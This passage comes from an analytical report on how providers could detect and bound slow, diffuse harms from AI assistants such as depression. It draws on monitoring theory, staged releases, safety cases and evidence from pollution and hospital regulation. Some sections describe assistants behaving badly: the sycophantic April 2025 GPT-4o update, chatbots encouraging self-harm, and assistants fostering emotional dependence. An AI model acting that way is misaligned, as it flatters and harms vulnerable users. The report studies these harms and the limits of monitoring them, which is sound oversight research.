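3. A range supplied by experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

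Their main example asks how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. Incident databases were little help. In the OECD's database, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025 after the removal of duplicates and general stories. So the researchers used second-tier evidence, combining OpenAI's published prevalence rates with estimates of how many people use chatbots:

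| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while each use becomes less harmful. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they give that classification a probability of 58.6%. They give a probability of 31.6% that the trend is unclassifiable and 9.8% that use is growing and each use is becoming more harmful.

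The calculation is useful because it shows each assumption, but the table's figures, which are in the millions, are much less reliable than the direction of the trend. The researchers estimated the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, and applied those results to other companies' chatbots as well. Ordinary conversations probably went wrong less often. The table also counts bad answers, not injuries, so it doesn't measure excess harm.

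Another weakness of comparing whole years, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, is that a harm that rises and falls within a year shows up only as part of a gradual trend. The method would therefore miss a bad update that the provider reversed within a week. They also say that some harms, including the one in their example, are too diffuse or private for incident reporting, and that measuring them requires surveys and data from providers.

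### Inferring hidden risk from behaviour

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates risk without waiting for incidents. It treats the AI system as a black box, predicts each exchange between the system and its surroundings, and calculates how improbable the actual exchange was. It also maintains estimates of three hidden risks, from the system's training data, its hardware and the model itself. If a risk rating exceeds its budget, the monitor can intervene, for instance by switching to a safer model.

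Incident reports are optional. Along with experiments and audits, they can provide examples of behaviour whose cause is known, which engineers use to train the monitor. CENTRY therefore infers which component of a system is probably becoming riskier, rather than estimating from an incomplete set of incidents how many people the system has harmed.

Connecting the ratings to actual harm requires a measure of harm to calibrate them against. For the hypothetical assistant, providers would need to know how much a given kind of conversation raises the chance of depression, and they don't. Banerjee and Raju also point out that a harmful exchange may be statistically unsurprising. For example, if an assistant has often flattered a lonely user, its doing so again is what a statistical model would predict.

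CENTRY comes with mathematical guarantees, including one on how quickly the monitor detects a lasting increase in risk. Let $\mu_0$ be the monitor's estimate when the increase begins, $z^*$ the level towards which the risk is moving, and $b$ the level that sets off an alarm. A share $a$ of the risk carries over from one round of monitoring to the next, and the estimate fluctuates randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected delay in rounds is then at most

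$$\frac{z^* - \mu_0}{(1-a)(z^* - b) - 0.8\,\sigma}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Suppose that $\mu_0 = 0$, $b = 1$, $a = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If the risk moves to 3, the expected delay is at most 25 rounds. If it moves to 1.5, which is still above the alarm level, the denominator is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. If it moves to only 0.9, the underlying risk never reaches the alarm level at all.

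The theorem also assumes that the risk follows a simple linear model with normally distributed noise, and that the monitor knows how the risk is changing from the moment the change begins. The second assumption leaves out much of what makes an unexpected harm hard to detect. The guarantee offers reassurance about large, well-understood shifts, but little about a slight rise in depression.

### What the GPT-4o episode tested

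The April 2025 update to GPT-4o tested a real monitoring process. OpenAI's checks before release missed the updated model's sycophancy, and managers released the update despite some testers' doubts. The company then took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to reverse the update.

OpenAI explained some of the gaps in its second account of the episode, published on 2 May. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but some expert testers were more worried about tone and style. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

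In its first account, a few days earlier, OpenAI gave the more general reason that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A larger A/B test would not have corrected this, because it would only have shown more precisely how much people liked the new model.

The company could recognise the problem within days because it was judging the assistant's behaviour, not users' health. Under the usual diagnostic criteria, symptoms must last at least two weeks to count as a depressive episode, so OpenAI could not have seen a rise in depression by that Sunday, even with everyone's medical records. If it had waited for such evidence, the update would have stayed in use for much longer. There is therefore a strong case for acting on bad behaviour before anyone can measure the harm.

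Later evidence suggests that OpenAI might not have noticed a slower effect, because the version it restored had similar faults. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, in conversations about conspiracy theories, apparent mania and pseudoscience. Another AI model played the user, and human graders scored each of the 20 replies in a conversation. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour as GPT-5.

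This was months after the rollback, and people were used to the faults that remained. The evidence is limited, with only 14 conversations for each model in each setting and no real users. But it does show that a model can return to its normal behaviour and still be unsafe.

Outside researchers usually test models through the API, the connection that software developers use, because it is cheap and easy to automate. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ordinary interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An outside estimate can therefore be wrong about the product people use, or out of date by the time it is published.

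### Harm that builds up before a crisis

Providers have put much of their effort into detecting crises, such as a user mentioning suicide. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that this often comes too late, because by the time a crisis message appears, the assistant may already have made the user more reliant on it, reinforced a one-sided view of a conflict or taken the place of other support.

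Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations. One said they hadn't noticed this shift until a conversation upset them. Another used the assistant for hours at a time and felt something like withdrawal when they cut back. These experiences might not trigger a crisis alert. The researchers want evaluators to study how use develops over weeks, and want assistants to limit long, repetitive emotional conversations.

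A defender of crisis detection could reply that its purpose is to prevent deaths, and that late help is much better than none. Watching for gradual harm would also require the provider to analyse months of intimate conversations from people who are mostly well, and would raise many false alarms. Limits on long conversations could hurt people like the study's participants, who valued the assistant partly because therapy was expensive or unavailable. The study also cannot show how often reliance turns into harm, because its 18 participants were chosen because they already relied on AI for support.

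That is a good reason to keep crisis alerts, but they don't measure accumulated harm. OpenAI has partly accepted this point by testing its models on warning signs spread over several conversations.

A provider could also work backwards from its crisis alerts, much as Moslemzadeh and colleagues did from heart attacks. It would match each user who had triggered an alert with several similar users who hadn't, and compare their earlier conversations. This would cost far less than following millions of people for a year, and could reveal patterns of use that tend to come before a crisis. The comparison couldn't establish whether the assistant had caused the crisis or whether people already in trouble had used it differently. It would also miss everyone who became depressed without triggering an alert, who could be most of the 50,000.

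## Whether a response process can be turned into a limit on harm

Monitoring that misses small harms can still support a limit on total harm if the provider knows how small a harm must be to escape notice. Undetected harms add up slowly over years, while large ones do damage quickly until the provider stops them. If the provider can quantify the damage from both kinds, it can turn its claim that its process is adequate into a claim that total harm will stay within a limit.

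### A bound for one harmful change

Suppose a provider makes one harmful change to a product, and $N$ people go on using it for $T$ weeks. Let $d$ be the lowest rate of excess harm, in cases per user per week, that the monitoring reliably detects, and let $r$ be the highest rate the change could cause. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier formula for harm from risky conversations.)

If the change does harm at a rate below $d$, it may continue for the whole period and cause up to $d \times N \times T$ cases. If the rate is above $d$, the provider recognises the harm after the detection lag $L_D$ and corrects it after the response lag $L_R$. The rate is never higher than $r$, so the total is at most $r \times N \times (L_D + L_R)$. One change can't be on both sides of $d$, so the larger figure is the limit:

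$$H \le \max\{\,d\,N\,T,\;\; r\,N\,(L_D + L_R)\,\}$$

Suppose a provider has 100 million users over four years, or 208 weeks. Let the detectable rate of harm, $d$, be one case per million users a week, and the worst-case rate, $r$, be one per 100,000 users a week. Detection takes 12 weeks and the response takes another four. Harm at the worst-case rate produces 1,000 cases a week for 16 weeks, or 16,000 in total. Harm just below the detectable rate produces nearly 100 cases a week, but it continues for all four years and reaches nearly 20,800.

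| Process | Most harm if detected | Most harm if undetected | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 16,000 | 20,800 | 20,800 |
| Both lags halved | 8,000 | 20,800 | 20,800 |
| $d$ halved | 16,000 | 10,400 | 16,000 |
| $r$ doubled | 32,000 | 20,800 | 32,000 |

Halving the lags saves up to 8,000 people from a serious failure, but it doesn't reduce harm below $d$, so the limit doesn't change. A provider that advertises a 24-hour response team has told a regulator only about $L_R$.

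Two of those terms, $d$ and $r$, are rates of harm to people, so a process claim still needs some outcome evidence. It needs less than a direct estimate of current harm does, because the provider has to show only what its monitoring would detect and how bad an undetected week could be. The value of $r$ may be harder to defend, because past incidents offer only some guidance and a new feature could do more damage than any of them.

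The bound also relies on three assumptions, none of which is safe to make: that the monitoring detects every harm above $d$ within the stated lag, that the correction removes all the excess harm, and that nobody suffers after-effects.

### Slow detection and blind spots

A fixed lag of 12 weeks is unrealistic, because small changes take longer to detect than large ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the mathematics of detecting a change in a stream of data as it arrives. However good the method, its average delay has a floor, which for rare false alarms is roughly

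$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms, and $D$ measures how different the data look after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect $\ln \gamma$ units before raising an alarm. When a language model starts to make things up, $D$ is about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word), so the minimum delay is only 1.3 tokens if the detector may raise one false alarm every 100 tokens on average.

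Evidence of extra depression accumulates far more slowly. The hypothetical assistant's users would have about 96,000 episodes of depression a week without it, and chance would move that number up or down by about 310. For an excess of $e$ cases a week, $D$ is approximately $e^2/(2 \times 310^2)$. If the provider sees every episode, knows the normal rate exactly and accepts one false alarm in ten years, an excess of 1,000 a week takes at least 1.2 weeks to detect on average, and an excess of 100 takes about 120 weeks. By the time of the alarm, the larger excess has caused 1,200 cases and the smaller one 12,000.

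So $d$ and the detection lag aren't independent. Even under these ideal conditions, an average lag of 12 weeks is possible only for an excess above about 320 cases a week. A smaller excess could continue for four years and cause up to 66,000 cases, three times the limit calculated above. The original $d$ of one in a million would suit a rarer illness. If the normal rate were a hundred times lower, the provider could detect 100 extra cases a week in little more than a week.

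Allowing more false alarms shortens the detection delay, within limits. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a data stream shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, and a detector flags the change 60 observations later. Halving the alarm threshold would have flagged it much sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

Some large harms go undetected because no indicator covers them, and repeating the tests doesn't help because each run has the same gap. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a harm will miss it three times in a row less than 1% of the time, but only if the errors are independent.

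Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems include such blind spots in their calculations. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) distinguishes failures that automatic checks reveal at once, failures that only a periodic test reveals, and failures that stay hidden until an emergency. In one of its configurations, tests every six months find 90% of the failures that the automatic checks miss. Over eight years, the remaining 10% account for more than 60% of the time when the system couldn't do its job.

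The effect can be large. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example of a system that closes valves when pressure rises too high. The system would reduce risk by a factor of 717 if its annual tests were perfect, but by a factor of 295 if they find 85% to 98% of hidden failures, depending on the component. The figure is 85% for the valves because their routine test doesn't check for internal leaks.

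Suppose that an AI provider's indicators also cover 85% of the ways in which a change could do harm at the worst-case rate. A covered harm costs up to 16,000 cases. One that isn't covered continues at 1,000 a week for four years and costs 208,000. The average is

$$0.85 \times 16{,}000 + 0.15 \times 208{,}000 = 44{,}800$$

and the blind spots account for 70% of it. A provider that wants to guarantee a limit, and not merely an average, would have to use the 208,000. An engineer can estimate coverage from databases of how valves have failed in the past, but nobody has a similar database for assistants and depression.

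### Partial correction and repeated changes

A provider can't confirm that a correction has reduced harm below the lowest rate it can detect. If a fix reduces the harm from 1,000 cases a week to just under 100, the provider's monitoring won't detect what remains. The bound must then include both the 16,000 cases before the correction and 19,200 over the remaining 192 weeks, or 35,200 in total. Something like this may have happened after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, since the version it restored also behaved badly in later tests.

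When several changes happen at once, each one is harder to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding tool perform worse. They lasted 34, 15 and four days. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Programmers could see these faults in their own work and had good reason to report them, so a lag of 12 weeks for a small rise in depression looks optimistic by comparison.

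Repeated changes can also defeat the bound without any single failure of monitoring. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. At that pace, a product would have 20 updates in four years. If each adds just under one case per million users per week, and the provider compares each version only with the one before, no comparison reveals a problem. By the end, the assistant is causing almost 2,000 extra cases a week, twice the supposed worst-case rate. With evenly spaced updates, the total is

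$$d\,N\,T \times \frac{20 + 1}{2} = 20{,}800 \times 10.5 = 218{,}400$$

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. Each proposed update made the software slightly worse in one respect and improved it by half as much in another. When the approval rule compared updates only with the current version, the software consistently deteriorated. Rules that required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version limited the decline.

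Comparing updates only with the original version wasn't enough either. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then its quality went up and down. This rule let it lose most of its gains because it was still no worse than the original.

An assistant's provider could apply the stricter rule by keeping some users on older versions and comparing every update with all of those versions. The provider could then detect the combined rise once it passed $d$. But old versions cost money to run, and people who stay on one for four years may come to differ from other users.

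### Limiting the number of people exposed

The provider directly controls one term in the bound, the number of people who get a new version. If it releases the version to 5 million people instead of 100 million, 16 weeks at the worst-case rate of harm would result in 800 cases instead of 16,000.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a way to decide how fast a staged release should grow. The company sets a budget for the total harm to people who receive the new version, and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, an algorithm estimates the remaining budget and calculates how many people can receive the version next. If the budget seems to be used up, that number falls to zero. Under the method's assumptions, the company can make an outcome-bounding claim from the process alone, stating in advance that the harm has, say, a 95% probability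 of staying within the budget.

The method suits outcomes that a company can measure during each stage, such as lost sales. Depression takes longer to appear and is harder to count. The method also assumes that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else. The guarantee covers only the staged release, which stops growing when half of the users have the new version. And 5 million people are too few to reveal a very small rise, so a harm that goes undetected in the early stages can still reach everyone.

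### The closest existing model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, have already written a safety case that joins a response process to a limit. It concerns people who might deliberately use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold. Four claims do most of the work:

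- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping inexperienced people along one named pathway.
- The developer's evaluations give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead, and that estimate is below the threshold.
- If the estimate starts to rise towards the threshold, the developer will bring it down within one month.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

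Together, the forecast and the promise mean that the developer should always have time to act before the risk becomes unacceptable. This argument counts as a conditional claim rather than a deferral because it includes a present estimate, a trigger and a deadline.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of one month is arbitrary. They check it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because anyone attempting such harm needs time to carry it out. A developer that responds within one month therefore has two months to spare. They also acknowledge that the argument fails if someone could do the harm in a few days.

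Diffuse harms lack most of what this method requires. There is no single named pathway, since an assistant might contribute to depression through flattery, late nights or the gradual loss of friends, and probably through routes nobody has thought of. There is also no risk model for calculating expected harm from what the developer can observe. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, several of which come from expert judgement. Experts could guess at the equivalent figures for depression, but they would have much less evidence.

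In the misuse case, the developer can also estimate $r$ by studying the assistant without its safeguards and treating that as the worst case. The developer has no comparable way to set an assistant's effect on mood to its maximum. Only the threshold is easy to supply, because a regulator could choose one, such as 60,000 excess episodes a year. Without a risk model, though, the provider couldn't tell whether it was about to cross that threshold.

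### Slow onset

If a harm takes months to develop, correcting its cause doesn't stop it at once. Suppose people become depressed 26 weeks after exposure. The first cases appear in week 26, and the provider recognises the problem in week 38 and corrects it in week 42. People exposed just before the correction will become ill in week 68. The harm therefore lasts 42 weeks, instead of the 16 it would last if new cases stopped at the correction, and at the worst-case rate it causes 42,000 cases. A six-month trial of the same change would have ended just as the first cases appeared.

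When harm develops slowly, a provider that monitors early signs can benefit. In the misuse case, the developer has time to act because the danger grows before anyone is hurt, and dependence may also grow visibly before it does lasting damage. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which people rated how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. Their ratings rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week, and faster when the researchers had made the AI more eager to form a relationship. A provider that surveyed its users could set a threshold on a similar measure and act within weeks.

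It would first need evidence that the measure predicts illness. The paper notes that growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, because it also happens in healthy human relationships.

### Harms that outlast the product

After-effects add to the bound in much the same way. If the excess rate fades gradually after a correction, and its total effect equals another $m$ weeks at full strength, the limit for a detected harm becomes

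$$r\,N\,(L_D + L_R + m)$$

With $m$ at 26 weeks, the total is again 42,000, and most of the harm comes after the provider has fixed the product. Cutting the response lag from four weeks to one would prevent only 3,000 cases.

Nobody has measured $m$ for depression caused by an assistant. The nearest evidence concerns skills, and it is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on 12 problems with or without AI help, then on three more without it. Those who had used AI did better at first. On the last three problems, they solved 57% and gave up on 20%, doing worse than the control group on both measures. More people seem to have dropped out of the control group than the AI group, which may have exaggerated the difference.

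*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also a randomised experiment, found no such harm. People who had used an AI assistant did no worse when answering follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did modestly better. The two experiments used different tasks. Both tested people almost immediately, so neither shows how long an effect would last.

Longer studies are less reassuring but harder to interpret. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news was true. Their unaided accuracy just after using AI fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 3.5 points, so people seem to have partly recovered between sessions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes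 a colonoscopy study at several centres. Doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so AI wasn't necessarily the cause.

The bound counts cases of harm, some of which can't be reversed, and a correction only prevents new ones. That may be tolerable when the harm is a few weeks of low mood, but not when it is suicide, so the provider has to work backwards from the number of deaths it could defend. To keep a detected failure below ten deaths with lags of 16 weeks, $r$ would have to be under six in a billion per user per week. Monitoring after release couldn't establish a rate that low without first allowing the deaths it was supposed to prevent. The evidence would have to come from testing before release, or from acting on dangerous replies without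 waiting for injuries.

### When the correction does harm

A response can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a company altered or ended users' relationships with an AI companion. Companies made 15 of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 cases, the researchers could compare Reddit posts from before and after the change. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately, and language associated with grief became more intense.

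These results come from automatic classifiers run on public posts, so they don't show how many people became ill. Apart from shutdowns and lost access, the list includes only changes that drew documented complaints, so it leaves out many that nobody minded. Still, within the list, reactions were worse on several measures when a change removed something that had supported the relationship, and when the company gave users no practical help with the transition. In 22 of the 30 cases, Do and colleagues found no such help.

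Suppose, for example, that a correction causes an episode of depression in one user in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 cases. If the original harm was 1,000 cases a week, the correction will have prevented as many cases as it caused after ten weeks. If it was 100 a week, that takes almost two years. A correction made in response to a false alarm causes 10,000 cases and prevents none. A provider therefore can't make up for weak monitoring by withdrawing features at the first sign of trouble.

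Warning people in advance may reduce their distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss. But giving notice also lengthens the response lag, and two weeks' notice would add 2,000 cases at the worst-case rate.

A provider can also let people go back to the old version. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that this partly relieved the distress after an update to a companion app. It makes sense when the update was the mistake, but if the old version was harmful, restoring it would leave the most attached users exposed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who believed a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to restore their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more sense of closure. A provider that has to withdraw a harmful version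 for good could tell users plainly that it won't return, and give them time to save their conversations and say goodbye.

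## Whether good processes have produced better outcomes in other fields

A process-adequacy claim rests on the assumption that a company with better planning and monitoring does less harm. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in factories and hospitals, where they could compare what an organisation did with what happened afterwards. Some results support the assumption, though the effect is often smaller than it first appears.

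### Planning laws and toxic releases

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Each factory set its own goals and chose its own methods. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 plants across the United States. Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to change production to create less waste. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds. That is substantial, since the average plant in the sample later used in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) released about 252,000 pounds a year.

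The study is good evidence for the process position. The laws required factories to plan even if their managers didn't care about pollution, so the result can't simply reflect conscientious firms choosing to plan. But the states chose to pass the laws, and they may have been taking other steps to reduce pollution at the same time.

In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller report a model whose results match Coglianese and Lazer's account of when such laws work best. In the model, the laws are also more likely to be cost-effective when the extent of the risk is uncertain, as it is for diffuse harm from AI assistants.

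But Bennear measured pounds of chemicals, not illness among people who lived near the plants. An equivalent finding for an AI assistant would show that planning reduces risky conversations, but not how much depression those conversations cause.

The factories also reported their own releases, and they didn't have to report a chemical if they used less than a certain amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 2,000 pounds to 1,900 lowers its actual releases by 5%, but its reported releases fall to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, which had a planning law. Ranking plants by their reported releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the list up to 45% of the time.

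This doesn't necessarily undermine the comparison between states, because plants in states without planning laws faced reporting thresholds too. But it would if the laws made plants more likely to fall just below a threshold. An AI provider could similarly appear to reduce harm if it counted only conversations that scored above some level on a classifier. A slightly milder tone could move thousands of conversations below the cut-off and leave users hardly any better off.

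### Less success elsewhere

Bui studied a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards and penalties for failing to report. She followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. Average releases were 39% lower after a state adopted a programme, but using a statistical model, she estimated that adoption itself reduced them by only about 12%. The rest of the fall presumably came from things like better technology, changes in output and other regulations. A provider that reports a drop in bad responses since it set up a safety team could easily give the team too much credit, because other changes may also have contributed.

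The programmes that worked best gave factories technical help and education. Penalties for not reporting mostly had no effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor themselves. Bui suggests the penalties failed because regulators couldn't check whether what factories told them was accurate. Filing fees tended to increase reported releases, possibly because they changed how factories reported rather than how much they polluted.

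Coglianese and Nash describe three other tests of management-based approaches, with less encouraging results:

- A survey of 3,200 factories compared those that had set up an environmental management system because a customer demanded it with those that had no system. Managers with a system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference in other areas.
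- More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary programme that the EPA launched in 1998. They could show large improvements since 1992, but many of these had happened before the programme began. The study concluded that the programme's own effect was "at best limited".
- Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved significantly after the EPA set a goal for it and focused managers' attention on it. The researchers gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

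Several people at the conference where researchers presented these studies doubted that a requirement to plan would by itself give firms enough reason to improve. Others thought the largest improvements needed big investments that a management system alone was unlikely to bring about. The paperwork also takes time, and one participant guessed that a single federal rule on chemical accidents took up nearly 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

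### Measuring process and outcome in medicine

Doctors have argued about similar questions for much longer. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging care by its structure, process and outcome. *Measuring of quality of care in patients with stroke* (Cho, Nam and colleagues, 2019) describes this model as the basic approach until the 1980s. Structure includes staff and equipment, process is what the staff do for patients, and outcome is what happens to the patients as a result. For someone with a heart attack, a specialist unit would be part of the structure, prompt aspirin part of the process, and survival the outcome.

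*Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) makes the best argument for measuring process. Mant and Hicks imagined two British hospitals, each with 450 heart attack patients a year. Hospital A uses none of four treatments known to save lives, and 30% of its patients die. They estimated that 14% would die if a hospital used all four on every suitable patient. Hospital B falls between the two. They then calculated how long it would take to show that B was better than A by counting deaths, and how long it would take by counting treatments.

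| Deaths at hospital B | Use of the treatments at B | Time needed, counting deaths | Time needed, counting treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56% | 1 year | under 2 weeks |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years | about 3 weeks |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

In the middle row, detecting a difference between the hospitals takes 1,350 patients in each if we compare deaths, but only 27 if we compare treatments. This is because the hospitals' use of the treatments differs by 31 percentage points and their death rates by only five, and a smaller difference takes more patients to detect.

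A process measure also shows what to fix. If too few patients receive aspirin, the hospital should give it to more of them. When the death rate is too high, the staff still have to find out why, and they can always argue that their patients were sicker to begin with.

All of this depends on large randomised trials having already shown that the treatments reduce deaths. Given that evidence, a hospital that used them more could be expected to save more lives. Mant and Hicks warn against measuring a process without such evidence. Their own review includes the example of intravenous magnesium, which an early pooled analysis had suggested helped heart attack patients, but large trials later failed to confirm the benefit. A regulator who had scored hospitals on magnesium use could have detected differences between them within weeks, but those differences would not have shown which hospitals were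 saving more lives.

Their assumed death rate of 30% makes the treatments' benefit look large. It was the worst rate in the Scottish figures they used, and about 11% of patients in the control groups of the main trials died. At an 11% death rate, the treatments would save five lives per 100 patients instead of 16. Differences in deaths would then be smaller and even harder to detect, which strengthens the case for counting treatments. But the calculation leaves out everything else that affects survival, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) points out that outcome measures can reflect all aspects of care, including those that nobody thought to measure.

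### How well hospital scores predict deaths

In 2005, Medicare, the US government health insurer, began publishing process scores for almost all acute care hospitals on a website called Hospital Compare. The scores covered ten recommended practices for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, many backed by good evidence.

Werner and Bradlow, in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), compared the scores of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. For heart attack, hospitals at the 75th percentile of scores had death rates 0.6 percentage points lower within 30 days, and 1.2 points lower within a year, than hospitals at the 25th percentile. The differences for heart failure and pneumonia were smaller still. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*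 (2006), studied 962 hospitals and found that heart attack scores explained only 6% of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates.

Other researchers drew a more favourable conclusion from similar data. The Commonwealth Fund (2007) summarises a Harvard study in which high scores went with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the three conditions. The two conclusions may differ mostly in how they present the results. Compared with a death rate of 10%, 7% lower odds mean a rate of 9.4%, and 15% lower odds mean a rate of 8.6%. Those differences are about as large as the ones Werner and Bradlow called small.

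A difference of 0.6 percentage points won't help a patient much in choosing between two hospitals, but among 100,000 patients it amounts to 600 deaths. Diffuse harm consists of small differences in risk like this one, spread across many people, so a process score that reliably predicted them would be valuable.

A greater problem is that higher scores may not cause the difference in deaths. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) compared the gaps in one-year deaths between high- and low-scoring hospitals with what trials of the measured treatments would predict. For most of the heart attack measures, the gap was three times the prediction. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin are probably better at many other things, and most of the difference in deaths seems to come from those. At that ratio, a low-scoring hospital that improved only the measured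 treatments could expect about a third of the benefit that the gap suggests.

Environmental researchers suspect the same of factories. Coglianese and Nash cite a study in which pulp and paper mills with committed managers polluted less. Such managers may also be more likely to set up a formal management system. If so, forcing a reluctant firm to adopt one would achieve much less. AI providers could differ in this way too. If the first companies to publish detailed monitoring plans had safer products, a regulator could easily overestimate the effect of requiring the same plans from everyone.

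### When scores rose and deaths did not fall

Hospital Compare later became a test of what happens when hospitals are under pressure to improve their scores. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2016), public reporting had dramatically increased adherence to the measured practices by 2008. Ryan et al. examined Medicare claims from 2000 to 2008 and found no reduction in deaths beyond existing trends for heart attack or pneumonia, and a modest one for heart failure.

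Several explanations are possible. The scores may have been mainly a sign of good hospitals, as Werner and colleagues suspected. Some hospitals may have improved their records more than their care. The gains may also have been real but too small to distinguish from the trend. Because nearly every hospital was in the programme, researchers had no obvious comparison group outside it.

Publishing outcomes didn't clearly help either. Medicare later added death rates to the website, but Medical Xpress (2016) reports that a study of hospitals representing about 85% of the national total found no better outcomes for any of the three conditions between 2005 and 2012. The researchers thought the benefits might take longer to appear. The result should also caution supporters of outcome limits, because a hospital doesn't learn how to lower its death rate from seeing it published.

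Death rates are also an uncertain guide to the quality of care. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found 36 relevant studies, and even those with similar methods reached conflicting conclusions. In one, hospitals that followed recommended practices more closely had fewer deaths, while another found no such link. *Global quantitative indices reflecting provider process-of-care* notes that the debate is somewhat circular, because critics judge process measures by outcomes and outcome measures by processes. If a hospital has good process scores and a high death rate, the data alone can't show which of the two is misleading. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they test what a treatment does without ranking hospitals by either measure.

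### Whether these conditions hold for AI assistants

Mant and Hicks's argument would apply to an AI assistant if someone had shown that a particular change in its behaviour prevents depression. A trial to show this would be expensive, because it might need hundreds of thousands of people in each group, but inspectors could then check very cheaply whether an assistant behaved that way. If one version encourages lonely users to contact friends in 60% of relevant conversations and another does so in 30%, inspectors could detect the difference with about 40 relevant conversations from each. Several providers could share the cost of the trial, or a regulator could pay for it.

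Unlike aspirin, an assistant changes over time. A new model might encourage users to see their friends just as often as the old one did, but flatter them in some new way that cancels the benefit. Providers also update their models so often that a year-long trial of each version would finish too late. A feature outside the model, such as a limit on session length, would probably carry over better from one version to the next. It would still need a trial first, because a limit that seems sensible could turn out not to help, as magnesium did.

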